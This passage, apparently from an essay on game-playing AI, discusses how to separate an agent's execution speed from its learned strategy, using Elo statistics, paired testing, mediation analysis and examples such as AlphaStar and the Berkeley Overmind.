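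Real tests have the same problem. In the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, one chess program scored 95.9 per cent in 3,200 games against another. This gave it a lead of 546 Elo, with a margin of error of 25 Elo at 95 per cent confidence. The same number of games between equally strong programs would have given a margin of about 12 Elo, even if no games were drawn.

The formula gives no answer if an agent never loses. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes 1,000 games in which a modern version of Stockfish beat an old program, Rebel 6, every time. Ignoring draws, this shows only that Stockfish's lead is probably more than about 1,000 Elo. By the same reasoning, AlphaStar's ten straight wins in December 2018 suggest a lead of at least 180 Elo over its two opponents, with no upper limit. Because the size of such a lead is unknown, it cannot be divided between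 execution and decisions.

Interactions are even harder to measure because the errors of all four cells combine. With 200 games per cell, the standard error of I in the example is 91 Elo, so even the interaction of −122 found when the agent with both advantages won 94.0 per cent could be due to chance. Against opponents 300 points stronger, the standard error falls to 61. Measuring I to within 50 Elo at 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,560 games per cell against the original opponents and about 1,130 against the stronger ones. Using opponents near the agent's own strength therefore cuts the number of games by more than half and makes the choice of curve less important.

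#### Pairing the games

Playing all four versions of the agent on the same maps, seeds and starting positions saves more games, because the luck they share partly cancels out. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a similar method for chess, in which the program's testers score games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins, and explains that this substantially reduces the testing they need. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Laskos, 2019) found that treating games as pairs lowered the variance by between 9 and 17 per cent, depending on the openings and the amount of computation. With a 17 per cent reduction, 83 games give the same precision as 100 games would without it.

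Each player should also play both sides. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* estimates that playing White adds about 35 Elo, which is more than the standard error of a rating difference estimated from 200 games between evenly matched players. In StarCraft, the players can swap starting positions.

Stockfish's testers also play fewer games by stopping a test as soon as the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses stated in advance. This requires a statistical test designed for early stopping, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks good produces many false positives.

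#### Repeating the training

Playing more games doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. In OpenAI's small-scale runs for Dota 2, identical training produced agents whose ratings varied by about 2 TrueSkill points, or about 56 Elo. If that is the standard deviation between runs, an estimate of a training method's strength based on one agent playing 200 even games has a standard error of 61 Elo. Playing 2,000 games reduces the error only to 57 Elo. Training three agents and playing 200 games with each reduces it to 35 Elo, with 600 games in total.

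## When the strategy depends on the speed

An agent learns its strategy using the execution it has during training. If it can control thirty units separately, training rewards it for building the units that gain most from separate control, and for starting fights that only such control can win. The resulting army suits this agent but may be a bad choice for anybody else. If an experimenter then slows the agent down, it still builds that army and loses with it. The agent looks like a poor strategist, although its choice was sound at its original speed.

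A frozen agent can also make control errors at a new speed, such as turning past a target. This problem is separate from having the wrong strategy for that speed, because an agent could learn to stop turning in time and still have the wrong army.

### The Berkeley Overmind

The Overmind, a Zerg program from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how closely a strategy can depend on execution. In 2010 it entered the first StarCraft AI competition, which used the original 1998 game and drew twenty-eight teams. According to EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), it won the full-game tournament mainly by harassing its opponents with Mutalisks.

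Mutalisks are fast flying creatures that can attack air and ground targets. The forum post *Starcraft AI Competition* quotes a team member on why the team chose them. Every additional type of unit needed its own control program, so the team looked for the single most effective type. People rarely built Mutalisks in large numbers because they had trouble keeping them apart, and a bunched flock is vulnerable to attacks that damage everything in an area. The team expected a computer to have no such trouble. Its program moved each Mutalisk by adding up virtual forces that pulled it towards targets and pushed it away from threats, and it learned the strength of these forces through repeated practice fights.

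The Overmind also used Mutalisks differently from human players. According to EIS, people stacked their Mutalisks on top of each other, which made it hard for a human opponent to single out the weak ones. But a stacked flock does less damage because some of the Mutalisks don't fire, so the Berkeley team kept theirs moving. Stacking would presumably give little protection against a program that can select a target without clicking on it. The value of a tactic can therefore depend on the opponent's execution as well as the player's own.

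Fast control did not make the Overmind unbeatable. Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Tale Of The Ultimate Starcraft AI* quotes a team member as saying that speed "is no substitute for knowing the right thing to do". The team's human expert was Oriol Vinyals, who had ranked among the top 16 players in Europe and later led the AlphaStar project. According to *Skynet meets the Swarm*, the program first beat him only after dozens of test matches, when he moved his defenders out of position for a few seconds and the Mutalisks killed his workers. At the competition, a former World Cyber Games player could still beat the best programs.

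The Overmind is good evidence that whether a strategy is sensible depends on how well the agent can execute it. It is weaker evidence about what training does, because people chose the Mutalisks, partly to save programming. None of these accounts describes a test with the Overmind slowed down. If its orders had been capped at a human rate, its Mutalisks would probably have bunched up and died to area attacks. Observers could then have blamed either the loss of speed or the decision to rely on Mutalisks, and the result would not have shown which explanation was right.

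### The missing cell

In the invented example from the discussion of retraining, the agent that trained slow never played fast. Suppose it now does and wins 72 per cent of its games, while the other three win rates stay the same.

| | Playing fast (m) | Playing slow (m′) | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained fast (d) | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Trained slow (d′) | 72% | 65% | 7 points |
| Lead of the policy trained fast | +8 points | −30 points | |

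Going from low to full speed raises the win rate of the policy trained fast by 45 percentage points and that of the other policy by 7. The S-shaped win-rate curve can't explain the difference, because the gains are still about 348 and 57 points on the Elo scale. The bottom row is even stronger evidence of a real interaction, because no change of scale can remove the reversal it shows, in which the policy trained fast leads at full speed and trails at low speed.

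With 200 games in each cell, the interaction of 292 Elo has a standard error of about 55, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 8-point lead at full speed is less certain, because its margin of error is slightly larger than 8 points. Confirming the reversal would require more games and several agents of each kind, since the lead compares two different agents and luck in training could produce it. The interaction depends only on how much each agent's Elo changes between the two speeds, so a lucky training run that made an agent equally stronger at both speeds, in Elo, would not affect it.

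### Direct and indirect effects

Speed affects an agent's win rate directly, by changing how well the agent can carry out a given policy, and indirectly, by changing which policy it learns. Statisticians call the indirect route mediation, and the policy is the mediator.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the distinction with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher would give patients the drug but keep their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, the researcher would withhold the drug but give patients the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

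In the game example, speed corresponds to the drug and the learned policy to the aspirin. Starting from the agent that trained and played slow, the effects are

direct: w(m, d′) − w(m′, d′) = 72 − 65 = 7 points

indirect: w(m′, d) − w(m′, d′) = 35 − 65 = −30 points

The indirect effect is negative because a slow player does worse with a policy that only a fast player can carry out. A human who copied the fast agent's army might do worse for the same reason.

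Pearl calls these natural effects, because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had with or without the treatment. A controlled direct effect instead holds the mediator at a value the researcher chooses. A test-time ablation measures a controlled direct effect: with the policy held at d, speed adds 45 points. One kind of direct effect can be zero when the other is not. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug works only with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled effect with aspirin is not. Speed could likewise add nothing to an agent's win rate until the agent learns to build an army that needs fast control.

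Game researchers can train two copies of the same starting network, one at high speed and one at low speed, then freeze both and test each at both speeds. This makes natural effects easier to measure in game agents than in people. Measuring them in people would generally require testing the same patients with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible.

The two natural effects add up to −23 points, but the total effect of training and playing fast instead of slow is 80 − 65 = 15. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that accounts for the difference by dividing a total effect into four parts. If the reference policy is d′, the parts are:

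| Part of the effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, with the policy learned slow | 72 − 65 | 7 |
| Interaction that does not require a change of policy | Zero, because d′ is the reference | 0 |
| The policy learned fast, played slow | 35 − 65 | −30 |
| Interaction that arises because speed changes the policy | (80 − 35) − (72 − 65) | 38 |
| Total | 80 − 65 | 15 |

The 38 points come from combining speed with a strategy that the agent learned because it was fast, so attributing them all to execution or all to decision quality would be arbitrary. The first two parts also depend on the reference. If the reference is d instead of d′, they become 45 and −38, and the total is still 15.

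Expressing the contributions as percentages makes the problem worse. A researcher who changes the playing speed before the policy would credit speed with 7 of the 15 points, or 47 per cent. One who changes the policy first would credit speed with 45 points, or 300 per cent of the total, and the policy with −200 per cent. Shellenberger (2024) warns in teaching slides on mediation that such proportions can be nonsensical when direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

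### Studies that fill some of the cells

A limited search found no study that measured win rates in all four cells for a game against opponents. Several studies cover part of the grid.

The agents in *At Human Speed* trained and played with the same delay, which gives only the fast-fast and slow-slow cells. The paper suggests that human limits might lead agents to strategies people find more interesting and relatable, but it measured rewards and wins and did not compare strategies. It does mention that Super Smash Bros. Melee professionals sometimes adapt to human limits by listening for cues instead of watching for them, because people react faster to sounds than to sights.

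Vinyals and colleagues write that StarCraft was designed for human limits and that removing them "changes the nature of the game". Their chart of agents under different action caps gives only a rating for each cap, although the experiment could also have shown whether the agents built different armies. Counting the units in each army might still have understated the effect of speed, because AlphaStar's training rewarded human-like openings and penalised departures from human play. An agent freer to depart from human play might have moved further towards armies that depended on its speed.

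The same paper explains why an agent may keep an old strategy after its execution changes. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds air units, because it hasn't yet learned to control them. Training can therefore leave it still building ground units, even if air units would eventually be better. If an agent retrains only briefly after a change of speed, it may get better at handling the old army without ever trying a new one.

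*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) trained an agent with a delay of 10 steps, then had it play with delays of 5 to 15. The agent did better when the delay was shorter. Its design leaves little room for an indirect effect. One part predicts the next state, one step at a time, and the other learns the value of each action as though it took effect at once. Neither part depends much on the training delay, which makes the agent easy to move between speeds but probably also prevents it from learning to prefer plans that suit a slow player.

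#### A full grid without opponents

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the four-cell design. Its agents combine a fast neural network with a slower search through possible future moves. While the search runs, the game continues and the network chooses the actions. The researchers trained agents whose searched move took effect after one, two, three or four frames, then tested each agent at all four delays. The table gives the scores for the shortest and longest delays.

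| Game | Trained at 1, playing at 1 | Trained at 1, playing at 4 | Trained at 4, playing at 1 | Trained at 4, playing at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 61.8 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 18.8 |
| Pac-Man | 3,235 | 1,869 | 2,904 | 1,132 |
| Snake | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In the invented example, training slow made an agent better at playing slow, but in all three games here, the agent trained with the longest delay did worse at that delay than the agent trained with the shortest. In Tetris it scored 18.8, compared with 69.0. An agent trained with a given delay should do at least as well at that delay as one trained without it, so these results suggest that training with the long delay went badly. Muppidi and colleagues think that training with a short delay often gives the agent cleaner estimates of how good a position is.

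Other features of the study limit what it shows about strategy. The agents were never truly slow, because the network could still act in every frame. The games have no opponents. The study trained only one agent for each delay and reported its best score across several amounts of search. Individual scores may be unreliable, since the Pac-Man agent trained with a one-frame delay scored 925 when playing with a two-frame delay but 2,579 with a three-frame delay.

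The study's main experiment is better evidence that decisions depend on available time. The researchers trained a small additional network to choose how long to search before each move. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, it chose longer searches when it had more time. The clock was one of its inputs, so it learned to adjust its searches to the time available instead of following one fixed pattern.

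### Running all four cells

To fill the grid for a competitive game, a researcher would train several pairs of agents, one in each pair at speed m and the other at speed m′. Every agent would then play at both speeds against the same pool of opponents.

An agent that trains at high speed through self-play also faces fast opponents. It may avoid a slow, expensive army because fast opponents would destroy that army, not because its own speed makes another army better. The difference between d and d′ would then reflect the opponents' speed as well as the agent's. Training both agents against opponents that play at the same fixed speed would prevent this.

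Confusion can also affect the fourth cell. An agent that has learned to stop turning 20 degrees early, to allow for a delay, will stop 20 degrees short when the delay disappears. The 72 per cent might therefore understate what its strategy could achieve at full speed. An action cap causes a milder problem. An agent that has never had spare actions may not use them when the cap is lifted. In either case, the researcher can let the agent practise at the new speed while holding its broad strategy fixed, and report the results from before and after.

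A different agent could train at both speeds and receive its current speed as an input. In the example, it might learn to use d when fast, winning 80 per cent of games, and d′ when slow, winning 65 per cent. Slowing it down would then lower its win rate by 15 points instead of 45, because it would switch to d′.

### If there is no single split

A sceptic could conclude that separating speed from strategy is hopeless, because if speed produced the strategy, it makes no sense to ask how much the strategy contributed on its own.

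The sceptic is right that no single percentage can describe the example. But each cell and each difference between cells is still well defined, and anyone with the two agents and the opponent pool can check them by playing more games. The differences also answer practical questions. For example, a slow player choosing between the two policies should take d′, which gives a win rate 30 points higher.

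We also need experiments to show whether strategy depends strongly on speed. If the slow-trained agent won 95 per cent of its games at full speed, speed would add about 404 Elo to its rating, fairly close to the 348 it adds for the other agent. A single rating difference would then describe the effect of speed on both agents reasonably well.

Running all four cells is expensive, so it helps to know which results point to which problem.

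| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen agent collapses at a delay too short for a person to notice | Confusion | Count overshoots and repeated orders, then let the agent practise with its strategy fixed |
| An agent retrained slow wins back many games with a different army | The old army needed speed | Let the retrained agent play fast, to fill the fourth cell |
| An agent retrained slow wins back many games with the same army | The old habits did not suit the limit | Retrain with the army fixed and see whether the recovery is similar |
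| An agent retrained slow does worse than the frozen agent under the same limit | Failed training | Start again from the frozen agent, with several training runs |
| A slow-trained agent gains nothing from playing fast | Its strategy does not need speed, or it has not learned to use it | Let it practise at full speed with its strategy fixed |
| Looser caps in training produce a weaker agent, as they did for AlphaStar | Training did not find the best available play | Train for longer, repeat the runs and count the kinds of army |
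| People who copy the agent's army lose with it | The army needs the agent's control, or the people need practice | Train a slow agent that has to build the same army |
| Speed is worth about the same Elo to both policies | The strategy depends little on speed | Repeat with other opponents before reporting one figure |
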